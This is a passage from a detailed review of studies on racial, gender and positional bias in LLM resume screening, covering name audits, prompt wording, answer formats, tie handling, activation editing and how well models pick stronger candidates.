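The researchers also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and suggest a common cause. The pattern depends almost entirely on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the race and gender gaps, calculated from the figures in the table, is about 0.3 with that model and roughly zero without it.

Small differences between models also deserve some caution. GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test, which used the same set of postings. The different names are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so something else probably changed between the two runs.

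### How both results can be right

An embedding model compares a resume's vector with the job advertisement's, without judging whether the applicant deserves an interview. A name can only move the resume's vector slightly closer to the advertisement's or further from it, depending on the training texts in which the name appeared. A chat model answers a question about hiring, and its developer has usually trained it further on how to answer people.

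Wilson and Caliskan's three models, from 2023 and early 2024, are also older than almost all of the chat models. Their simulation kept 10% of the resumes, while most of the chat models passed 40% or more. Changing only how common the names were reversed the result for the embedding models, so the studies' different lists of names could explain part of the difference between them.

So the two results don't contradict each other, but we can't tell which of these differences matters most because neither study varied them one at a time. An employer that uses an embedding model to cut a large pool and a chat model to judge the remaining applicants could have both problems.

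### Several verdicts on GPT-3.5

Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, and other researchers have reached different conclusions about GPT-3.5. This evidence is not enough to conclude that models from 2023 were biased against Black applicants and women and that later models reversed this.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) ran the most realistic of these tests in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They used a public records request to obtain applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and studied the 801 applicants who had submitted both a resume and a video interview, which was transcribed by software. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, pronouns and other clues. The models summarized each version and then rated it from 1 to 5.

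GPT-3.5 gave higher average ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. Most of the other seven models did too, although the two from Mistral showed smaller differences by race. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, removed the interviews, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

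The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same conclusion. By then the researchers had tested eleven models. They report in the supplement that the differences in ratings would change hiring rates by a few percentage points.

In a third experiment, described in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai had five models score about 361,000 invented resumes from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points and White women 0.22 points above White men with the same qualifications, but it scored Black men 0.30 points below them.

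If we average the two genders in these figures, Black applicants lose only about 0.07 points, which almost completely hides the penalty for Black men. Gao and colleagues report race and gender separately, so a model that favours Black names overall in their table could still disadvantage Black men.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two further audits that used the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in resume screening, and the other found neither.

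These studies used different resumes, names and questions, and sometimes different versions of the model, so they can all be accurate. Together they show that a model doesn't have a single racial bias that every test will detect. The reversal is well established for Gao's test, in which every model got the same question, but it is much less certain that it happened across LLMs in general.

The preference for women has more support. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between pairs of resumes for 70 professions, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. This preference may not extend to pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended lower salaries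 for them than for otherwise identical men.

Findings on race are less consistent, even among recent studies. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested leaned towards names that were more popular, more female and more stereotypically White. The tasks were contrived and didn't involve resume screening, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models favour Black names in every setting.

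The newest models may have little bias in either direction when they judge one resume at a time. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models shortlisted 56% of candidates. The rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black names than for White names, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. An average gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's is therefore unlikely, at least for these models and the 12 basic resumes in the test.

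### Is later training the cause?

LLMs first learn from huge amounts of text, then go through post-training, or alignment, to make them give the kinds of answers developers want. Gao and colleagues suggest that models learned to favour White names from the original text, that early post-training overcorrected, and that better methods then moved them towards neutrality. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training, but say the cause of the disparities is unclear.

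The guess is reasonable, because developers do train models to avoid discriminatory answers, and a model that learned to be especially careful about unfairness to minorities and women might give them slightly higher marks. The embedding models' preference for White-associated names also fits, since their extra training was mostly for matching texts rather than answering people. But that preference depended on which names the researchers chose, so it isn't strong support for the guess.

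Other results fit this explanation less well. The same developer released the two Llama models within four months of each other, yet the smaller one favoured Black names by 3.01 points and the larger one showed no clear gap, so size or some other difference between them must matter too. The supposed return to neutrality depends mainly on OpenAI's models. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Developers also change the original training text between generations, which could shift a model's preferences without any change in post-training.

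Researchers could test this directly by giving the same resumes to one model before and after post-training. Meta publishes both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest racial gap among the fourteen. A model without post-training often doesn't follow instructions, but researchers could compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". None of these hiring studies reports a before-and-after comparison, so the effect of post-training remains a hypothesis.

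### Bias by educational background

An applicant's school, like their name, can suggest who they are. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to both. The researchers took 400 pairs of real resumes and job descriptions from 40 occupations and made 80 versions of each. The schools included Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs), women's colleges and lesser-known colleges. Twelve models then scored how well each resume fitted the job, from 1 to 10.

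For each model, the researchers counted the occupations in which a characteristic affected the scores. Llama-1, the oldest Llama model, showed gender bias in around 60% of occupations and racial bias in around 80%. It was also barely better than chance at recognizing suitable candidates. Name effects had almost disappeared in the newer Llama and GPT models, but school effects were more persistent. The share of occupations with school effects rose from 20% in Llama-3 to 40% in Llama-3.1.

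The 40% measures how widespread the effect was, not how large. For Llama-3.1, the average effects were tiny. Compared with an Ivy League degree, a degree from a women's college lowered scores by 0.003 to 0.034 points out of 10, depending on the type of occupation, and one from an HBCU raised them by up to 0.031. Averaging may hide larger effects that cancel out, and the regression used L1 regularization, which shrinks small effects, often to zero. For the same reason, the paper's finding of no clear bias in GPT-3.5 doesn't rule out a gap of the size that Gao and colleagues measured.

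A preference for a school is also harder to judge as unfair. A name has nothing to do with ability, but an employer might argue that admission to a selective university is evidence of it. Under the first section's definition of "equally qualified", the fairness of the preference depends on whether the school counts as a relevant attribute for the job. The employer's argument is weaker when a system marks down women's colleges as a group, as Wilson and Caliskan mention a recruiting tool developed by Amazon did.

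### An average gap of zero

A model can show no significant average gap between groups and still treat individuals differently because of their names. In Gao's race test, GPT-oss-120b favoured Black names by 0.16 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in 2,803 pairs of identical profiles it passed only one candidate, the White-named one in 1,382 pairs and the Black-named one in 1,421. The model passed only 13% of all profiles, so for nearly half of those it passed, it rejected the identical profile under the other name.

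Some of these splits may have nothing to do with names. The researchers used the setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible, but Vohra and Ravikiran point out that this doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Running the same profile twice under the same name would show how many splits are noise. Either way, those applicants' results depended on something other than their qualifications.

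*Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined unusually large changes in models' summaries of resumes when the names were changed. Hispanic, Asian and White women's names were often among those with the most extreme changes, but the direction varied between models. An audit that reports only averages could miss these changes.

### From small gaps to lost places

Even a difference of a third of a point out of 100 can affect who gets through when there is a cut-off. In the experiment by An and colleagues, about 35% of applicants would pass a cut-off of 80. With that cut-off, GPT-3.5's scores would lower Black men's chances of passing by 1.4 percentage points compared with White men's, and raise Black women's by 1.7.

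For Black men, this means about 4% fewer places. If scores follow a bell curve, as in the first section's example, a penalty of the same size would reduce their places by about 6% to 7% when one in ten White men passes, and by about 10% when one in a hundred does. Gaebler and colleagues also found the largest differences in hiring rates at the highest cut-offs. These effects are still much smaller than those of AI-written summaries in the shortlist simulation, but applicants can't avoid them by choosing a different writing tool.

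### What a name test can miss

Names convey race and gender to models. When Gaebler and colleagues asked models to identify both from the altered applications, the answers usually matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. But as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) puts it, a name "rarely points to one clean attribute". It can also suggest age, social class or foreign birth, and some names are rarer than others. A gap in results between two lists of names can therefore reflect these other differences as well as a model's response to race.

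Most of these experiments also tested a developer's model directly, whereas employers often buy a finished product. A vendor might add its own instructions, combine the model's score with other rules, or remove names before the model sees the resume. Testing GPT-4o-mini alone, for example, can't establish whether a product built on it favors some names over others.

Removing names would eliminate the gap in any test that changes only names, but it might do little for real applicants. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the Texas applications, GPT-3.5's selection rates for different groups hardly changed relative to one another. Software could still predict race and gender from the remaining text almost as well as before, perhaps because past jobs and ways of speaking differ between groups. Some of the differences in selection rates may reflect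 differences in qualifications, which a name test can't measure. But an employer that removes names can pass such a test and still have a screener that responds to race or gender in other ways.

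## How the wording and format of the screening task change who is picked

Most of the name tests in the previous section gave a model one resume and a short question. Employers' instructions may be longer, and may describe the company, ask for only the best applicants, or tell the model to compare two people instead of judging one. Changes like these can alter a model's decisions even when the resumes stay the same. The largest effects so far come from company descriptions and the order in which applicants appear. The most careful test of rephrasing alone found no effect.

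### A careers page in the prompt

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) put Black or White and male or female names on each of about 120 real resumes from information technology workers, then asked seven models whether to interview the candidate. With a basic prompt, the gap between Black and White names was 2 percentage points or less for every model. The researchers then added details to the prompt, including an employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page.

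The table shows the results with Meta's page. Positive gaps favour Black names or women, and each figure is an average over four anti-bias instructions.

| Model | Passed, basic prompt | Passed, Meta prompt | Race gap, basic | Race gap, Meta | Gender gap, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 1.9 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | −0.7 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 68% | 1.1 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
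| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | 1.1 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Lower pass rates account for some of the increase. Under the bell-curve model from the first section, a fall in Mistral's pass rate from 87% to 40% would widen the gap from 1.9 points to about 3.5 points, even if the underlying bonus stayed the same. The actual gap was 11.6 points, so the company text must have done more than make the model stricter.

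Nobody has established what else Meta's page did. Its statement about wanting people from varied backgrounds might encourage a model to favour minority candidates, but gaps of a similar size remained in the three commercial models when Karvonen and Marks deleted it. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. An employer's name is probably not enough to produce such gaps by itself, since Gao and colleagues named a real employer in every posting in their fourteen-model audit and mostly found gaps below one point.

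The "realistic" prompts also lacked a list of job requirements, which most real ones have. In the discussion of *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, a post about the experiment, the researchers explained that the resumes varied so much that most wouldn't have suited any one job. Leaving out the requirements was therefore reasonable, but it meant the models had little besides a page about company values to judge fit. A detailed job description might reduce the gaps, but the researchers didn't test this.

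### Asking for the top 10%

In another version, the models were told that the job drew more than 200 applications for 10 interviews and that only candidates in roughly the top 10% should pass. They also had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. With Meta's page but no mention of the top 10%, this reasoning step had kept the race gap close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash and below 3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the instruction to be selective raised the gap to about 7 points for Gemini and 8 for Claude.

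For GPT-4o, the demand hardly changed the percentage-point gap between candidates with Black and White names, but it raised the ratio of their pass rates. Without the demand, the model passed 81.8% of candidates with Black names and 77.9% of those with White names, a ratio of 1.05. With it, the rates were 22.3% and 17.7%, a ratio of 1.26. Women passed 1.5 times as often as men.

GPT-4o passed 20% of candidates, Gemini 2.5 Flash 47% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62%, all well above 10%. A model that sees one resume at a time has no information about the rest of the pool, so it can only estimate the cutoff for the top tenth. A vague cutoff may give irrelevant details more influence on the decision.

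### Four anti-bias instructions

Every prompt in these experiments already told the model not to discriminate, in one of four ways:

- A short reminder that discrimination is illegal.
- A forceful warning that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, including in favour of historically disadvantaged groups.
- An instruction to check for hidden assumptions, such as requirements that might needlessly exclude protected groups.
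- A long statement of fairness principles, which also warns against favouring any group with good intentions.

None of the four instructions reliably prevented the gaps. With Meta's page, the race gap averaged 6.4 points across the seven models with the forceful warning and 8.5 with the long statement. The best instruction also depended on the model. The forceful warning cut Mistral's gap to 4.1 points, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three instructions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 10.8 points with the same warning. Telling screeners to ignore authorship was similarly unreliable against the preference for AI-written summaries, working well for only one of three models.

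Every prompt included the anti-bias instructions, so the experiment can't measure how much they helped. The gaps might have been larger without them, but they might also have been smaller, since the third instruction is to think about protected groups while deciding.

### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the models' internal processing. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises it layer by layer. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a particular direction in this space of numbers. The method, affine concept editing, finds the direction for race or gender and fixes every activation at a neutral point along it:

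1. Run invented scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and White people, through the model. Average the activations for each group at each layer to get $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number by how much it normally varies, then rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u$.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

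$$b=\tfrac12\left(\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle\right).$$

4. While the model screens a resume, replace each activation $v$ with

$$v'=v-\left(\langle v,u\rangle-b\right)u.$$

Here $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far the activation lies along the direction. If the averages for the two groups are 3 and 1, the midpoint is 2. Activations at 3.4 and 0.8 both move to 2 and are otherwise unchanged. The researchers applied the edit for race and gender together, at every layer and for every piece of text. The simpler approach of setting the value to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

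With Meta's page, the edit brought the average race gap to within 0.6 points of zero in all four open models. The largest remaining average gender gap was 2.4 points, for Mistral. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, and under one instruction Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

The edit also worked when the resume suggested race through a college instead of a name. The researchers added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or another college (Georgetown or Emory). Gemma-3 12B favoured the Howard and Morehouse versions by about 7.6 points before the edit and the Georgetown and Emory versions by about 2 points after it.

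The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three models and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It also changed how many people passed, which is more worrying for an employer. With Meta's page, Gemma-3 12B had passed 48% of candidates with White names and 59% of those with Black names. After the edit it passed 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that alone should have left the common rate between 48% and 59%, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient for some other reason. Mistral became slightly stricter, passing about 33% of both groups.

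Nobody measured whether the edited models still picked the better candidates, and MMLU is a poor test of that. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents GPT-4o or Claude from its developer can't apply it.

### One applicant or two

In Rozado's experiment, 22 models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of them significantly favoured the first candidate. This effect was larger than the models' preference for women, whom they chose in 56.9% of pairs.

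A small example shows how to separate the two effects. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs, each with one man and one woman, and sees every pair in both orders:

| Order | Woman picked | Man picked |
|---|---|---|
| Woman first | 70 | 30 |
| Man first | 43 | 57 |
| Both orders | 113 | 87 |

Women win 113 of 200 decisions (56.5%), and the first candidate wins 70 + 57 = 127 (63.5%). A researcher who always listed the woman first would report that the model picks women 70% of the time, but one who always listed the man first would conclude that it prefers men. When both orders are used, each sex benefits equally from coming first, so order cannot explain why women's share is 6.5 points above one half.

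The invented numbers are close to the real ones. Let $w_1$ be the chance that a woman wins when she comes first and $w_2$ her chance when she comes second. If the two orders are equally common, Rozado's totals give

$$\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}=0.569,\qquad \frac{w_1+(1-w_2)}{2}=0.635,$$

so $w_1$ is about 70% and $w_2$ about 43%. For an individual applicant, being listed first mattered more than being a woman. Because Rozado swapped the names within each pair, neither sex had the better resumes overall.

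Other small cues changed the results. Stating each candidate's gender in a separate field raised the share of women chosen to 58.9%. Candidates with pronouns after their names were chosen over those without 53% of the time. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for men and "Candidate B" for women, the models slightly favoured A. The difference between men and women disappeared once each label was given to both sexes equally often.

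The preference for women nearly disappeared when the models rated one resume at a time from 1 to 10. Women's average rating was only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and the difference was not significant for any single model. A model using a rating scale can give both candidates an 8, but in a comparison it has to pick one, so even a slight preference can decide the result. All the resumes were LLM-written and closely matched, which makes close calls more common than in a typical applicant pool.

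Who is picked may also depend on whether the model is choosing someone for a good outcome or a bad one. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a follow-up for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, tested how 20 models chose between people in situations other than resume screening. When the outcome was good for the person, such as a promotion, the models picked women 56.4% of the time and the first candidate 57.2% of the time. When it was bad, such as a layoff, they picked women 48.7% of the time, and order mattered little or not at all. An employer who asks a model whom to reject might therefore get different gaps from one who asks whom to interview, though this experiment didn't test that on resumes.

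### Six answer formats for the same resumes

Roy and colleagues compared six answer formats more systematically, using four models and 210 resumes for 14 jobs. The formats included a yes-or-no decision, a grade from 1 to 5 and a score from 0 to 100. The table shows the percentage of jobs for which the average judgement fell after the researchers deleted one required qualification from a resume.

| Model | Yes or no | Grade, 1–5 | Score, 0–100 |
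|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 93% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 43% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% |

This measure makes the scores look better than they are, because it counts any fall in the average, however small. A score that drifted randomly between runs would fall about half the time. But when two required qualifications were missing, scores fell in 93% to 100% of jobs, which chance can't explain. Even then, Nemotron-3-Ultra's yes-or-no answers didn't change in any job.

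The fourth format, a checklist of individual qualifications, should be the easiest for a recruiter to verify. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but when three required ones were removed, detection rates for the missing evidence ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. A recruiter who trusted the MiniMax-M3 checklist would often believe that an applicant had a skill that was not on the resume.

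The last two formats, pairs and lists of four, had large order effects, but in the opposite direction to those Rozado found. In pairs, all four models picked the stronger resume more often when it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. That model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger resume less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues infer that the weaker resume was more likely to win, but the format allowed ties, which may explain some of the cases where the stronger resume wasn't picked. In lists of four, the strongest resume did best when it was listed last.

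Some models favour the first position and others the last, so an employer can't correct for order by assuming that the same position always has the advantage. Rozado recommends averaging several evaluations in random order. For a pair, showing both orders is enough to balance the positions, and a candidate who is picked only when listed first should not be counted as the winner.

The researchers also tested names by having models score one resume at a time from 0 to 100. They found no significant difference between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. With names common in the United States, they found 29 significant differences between groups, all from Nemotron-3-Ultra. This fits Rozado's finding that gaps are small when models rate resumes one at a time.

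Individual scores could still differ by name. After the researchers removed two qualifications from one software resume, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, although both had scored 85 with the complete resume. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, and other examples went in the opposite direction, so it is not evidence of bias against one caste.

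### When the model may not call a tie

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, show that results can depend heavily on whether the model may answer "tie". They gave nine open models 41,717 comparisons of resumes that differed only in a short section about community work, activities and interests, which could hint at ethnic background. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the models called at least 94% of the pairs equal. When the prompt did not allow ties, the models mostly picked whoever came first, and candidates from other backgrounds were selected 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates. If every comparison had one winner, that ratio would mean about 28 wins for candidates from other backgrounds to every 72 for Anglo candidates.

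Chen and Xiao call the 28–72 split spurious because it vanishes when ties are allowed. They attribute it to the order of the resumes and a preference for resumes with more content. But if they showed these pairs in both orders, as in their main comparison, a preference for the first position would cancel out and couldn't produce the split. More importantly, an employer with one interview slot left has to choose between two equal applicants. If the employer's system makes the model choose, the split will affect applicants whatever its cause. Allowing ties and breaking them at random would be fairer.

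### Summaries between the resume and the decision

In some screening systems, one model summarizes an applicant and another model, or a recruiter, judges the summary. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem and colleagues had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented resumes. Each resume appeared under eight names, which suggested four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. The first three sentences of a summary had to state facts from the resume, and the fourth had to explain how well the applicant suited the job.

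The factual sentences hardly changed when the name changed. The fourth sentence was usually stable too, but sometimes changed a lot. In one summary for a chief executive's job, the applicant was credited with "the ability to direct staff" when given an Asian woman's name and "staff management" when given a Black man's name.

To see whether such differences affect decisions, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rated applicants' fit from 1 to 10. The researchers measured a flip rate, the share of pairs of names for which one version passes a cut-off and the other fails. If $k$ of the eight versions pass, the rate is

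$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28},$$

so six passes and two failures give 12 disagreements among 28 pairs, or 43%. The table shows the average over 5,000 sets of eight, with summaries by Gemma and a cut-off of 6.

| What the rating model read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The resume | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the evaluative sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the models rated resumes directly, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When the models saw only the evaluative sentence from a summary, these differences almost disappeared, but the decisions became less stable, with more applicants' results depending on the name. An audit of group averages would therefore make this change look like an improvement. Full summaries were about as stable as resumes on average, so most of the danger lies in relying on the evaluative sentence alone.

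The results also varied when the name stayed the same. Between 72% and 88% of the cases with an extreme change after a name swap also changed unusually much when the researchers reran the model under the same name, so some of the flips in the table would probably have happened without a name change. As a simple safeguard, Nghiem and colleagues recommend running each summary twice and having a person review the applicant if the two versions differ greatly.

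### A preregistered test of format

The question format might reverse a bias. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them in side-by-side rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed their main comparison before collecting data. They put 40 names on each of 12 applications per field. Five models from 2026 rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four.

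The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four demographic groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance. They therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the $k$-th to be at most $0.05k/36$. None of the 36 results passed. The hiring ratings still slightly favoured Black names, by 0.047 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The difference between the rating and ranking results was close to zero, but its interval was too wide to rule out a reversal on its own.

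When all four applications in a ranking were identical except for the name, the models always called them equal. More informative rankings mixed stronger and weaker applications and balanced the names across them. In these, being listed first gave an application an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The sample was too small to establish that order mattered more than demographics, but it mattered at least about as much.

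Rewording the instructions had an effect of about 0.01 points once the researchers balanced the pairing of names and applications. Before that, applications with Black names had scored 0.32 points lower under one new wording, largely because the schedule had accidentally paired those names with weaker applications. These applications had scored lower under the original wording too.

These results are compatible with the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, because Vohra and Ravikiran used very short prompts with no company description and no instruction to pick only the top 10%. Those prompts were similar to the basic prompt under which the older models also looked nearly unbiased. The newer models may be fairer, or they may show similar gaps once a prompt includes a careers page. Adding a careers page to the prompts while keeping the same balanced applications would test this directly.

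## Can the models pick the better candidate?

A resume screener has to recognise the stronger applicants as well as treat groups alike. Choosing applicants at random would treat every group alike on average, but it would be useless to an employer. Castleman and colleagues tested whether models could recognise stronger applicants, using pairs of resumes constructed so that one was better. Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate of the nine models they tested, picked the better resume 96% of the time.

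The evidence from real hiring is weaker. In two studies, general-purpose LLMs scored candidates who got an interview or a job higher than those who didn't only 62% to 77% of the time. Nobody seems to have published a study that links an LLM's resume scores to how well the candidates later did the job.

### Two tests, worked on one pair

As described in the first section, the researchers added one to three qualifications to a base resume or removed one to three from it. This produced 2,361 pairs in which one candidate was better qualified. Another 4,448 pairs had equally qualified candidates whose resumes differed in wording and demographic signals. The model received both resumes and the job description, wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, and answered "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN".

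The first test, criterion validity, is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the better resume. If $S$ is the set of such pairs, $c^+$ the better resume, $c^-$ the worse one and $P$ the model's answer, then

$$\text{criterion validity}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(c^+,c^-)\in S}\mathbb{1}\left(P(c^+,c^-)=c^+\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Abstaining counts as an error, just as picking the worse resume does.

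The second test, discriminant validity, is the share of equal pairs in which the model declines to choose. With $E$ as the set of equal pairs and $\bot$ for an abstention,

$$\text{discriminant validity}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(c_A,c_B)\in E}\mathbb{1}\left(P(c_A,c_B)=\bot\right).$$

One sample pair of resumes is for a product manager job adapting software for foreign markets. The base resume lists more than three years of this work and a degree in business administration. The better version has a computer science degree instead and adds experience with automation and AI tools, both of which the employer prefers. In the first test, a model scores 1 for picking the better version and 0 for anything else. For the second test, the researchers would reword the base resume without changing its qualifications and give the copies names or awards that suggest different groups. The model would score 1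 only if it abstained.

Even this pair differs in more than one qualification. The researchers had told the writer model to keep the length about the same, and the new line about AI tools replaced one about managing suppliers' service agreements and project budgets. The summary still mentions vendor management, but a hiring manager who cared about budgets might reasonably hesitate between the two resumes. Castleman and colleagues checked 80 pairs by hand, removed four with minor errors, and filtered out pairs with only trivial edits. These corrections changed no model's score by more than 3 points.

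### Results by model

The table shows how often each model picked the better resume. In each range, the lower figure is for resumes written by Claude and the higher for those written by Gemini. The last column gives the share of a model's errors in which it picked the weaker resume instead of abstaining.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Errors that were wrong picks |
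|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 16% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 7% |
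| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4's 96% accuracy is an average over the three levels of difficulty. When the resumes differed by one qualification, it picked the better candidate about nine times in ten, and these pairs account for roughly three quarters of its errors.

Most models erred mainly by abstaining, or choosing neither resume. Only Llama 3.1 8B usually erred by picking the weaker one. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the weaker resume in only about 3 pairs in 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B picked the better resume in about 47% of the hardest pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. If an employer chose at random whenever the model abstained, its accuracy on those pairs would rise to about 72%.

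Some of the abstentions that count as errors are defensible. In one pair, the better resume added only a sentence claiming "technical curiosity and passion", and six of the nine models abstained. In another, the employer asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience". One candidate had a computer science degree from Harvard, and the other listed no education but had a work history that may have counted as equivalent. Seven of eight models abstained.

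All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and the newer and larger ones generally did better, so current models may well score above 96% on pairs like these. But Roy and colleagues found order effects, which show that newer models can still make mistakes on such pairs.

Small models that score resumes one at a time are less accurate. In their experiment on rewording, Chen and Xiao found that the best of six small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 78% of pairs. Changing only the presentation of the resumes altered 29.6% of its pairwise results. Those changes can include corrected mistakes and moves into or out of a tie, so the figure isn't an error rate. The model scored the stronger candidate higher in only 62% of pairs when the researchers sent the prompt as plain text instead of in the model's usual chat format.

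### Choosing between equals

A model that always abstained would score 100% on the second test and zero on the first, so a good screener has to do well on both. The next table gives the results for software engineering jobs. For the columns marked "real", the researchers edited anonymized resumes posted on Reddit to create pairs with a known order.

| Model | Picked the better resume, invented | Picked the better resume, real | Abstained on equals, invented | Abstained on equals, real |
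|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 92% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 81% | 37% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 83% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 90% | 75% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 70% | 72% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 66% | 18% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 43% | 96% | 98% |

Gemma 3 12B looked excellent on the first test, but it chose a winner in 63% of the invented pairs of equally qualified candidates. Some models acknowledged that two candidates had the same qualifications but still picked one, citing reasons such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

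On real resumes, accuracy fell by an average of 9 points, almost entirely because models abstained more often. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still almost never picked the weaker candidate. The sample had only ten resumes for each of two occupations. In a separate check on invented resumes for nurse practitioners, accuracy was 6 points lower than for software engineers.

The wording of the prompt also affects how readily a model abstains. Castleman and colleagues report that results varied by only about 4% on average across three versions of the prompt, but some changes were much larger. When a person reworded the prompt, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on unequal pairs fell from 96% to 69%, while its score on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%.

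Castleman and colleagues argue that screeners should abstain when in doubt, since an abstention harms an applicant less than a wrong rejection. This is true if a recruiter then looks at both resumes, but if the software breaks the tie itself, the better candidate may still be rejected.

### Which groups the models favoured

When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The gaps were smaller or reversed for a sales job that required German.

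Even when the models were allowed to abstain, some picked equally qualified Black and White nurses at very different rates. GPT-4o mini picked the Black candidate in 42% of pairs and the White candidate in 21%. The corresponding figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 37% and 14%, while GPT-5 picked each in 8%. Among wind turbine technicians, GPT-4o mini picked the woman in 49% of pairs and the man in 33%. The paper's results by race for software engineers are unreliable because they are identical to those in its gender table, probably through a copying error.

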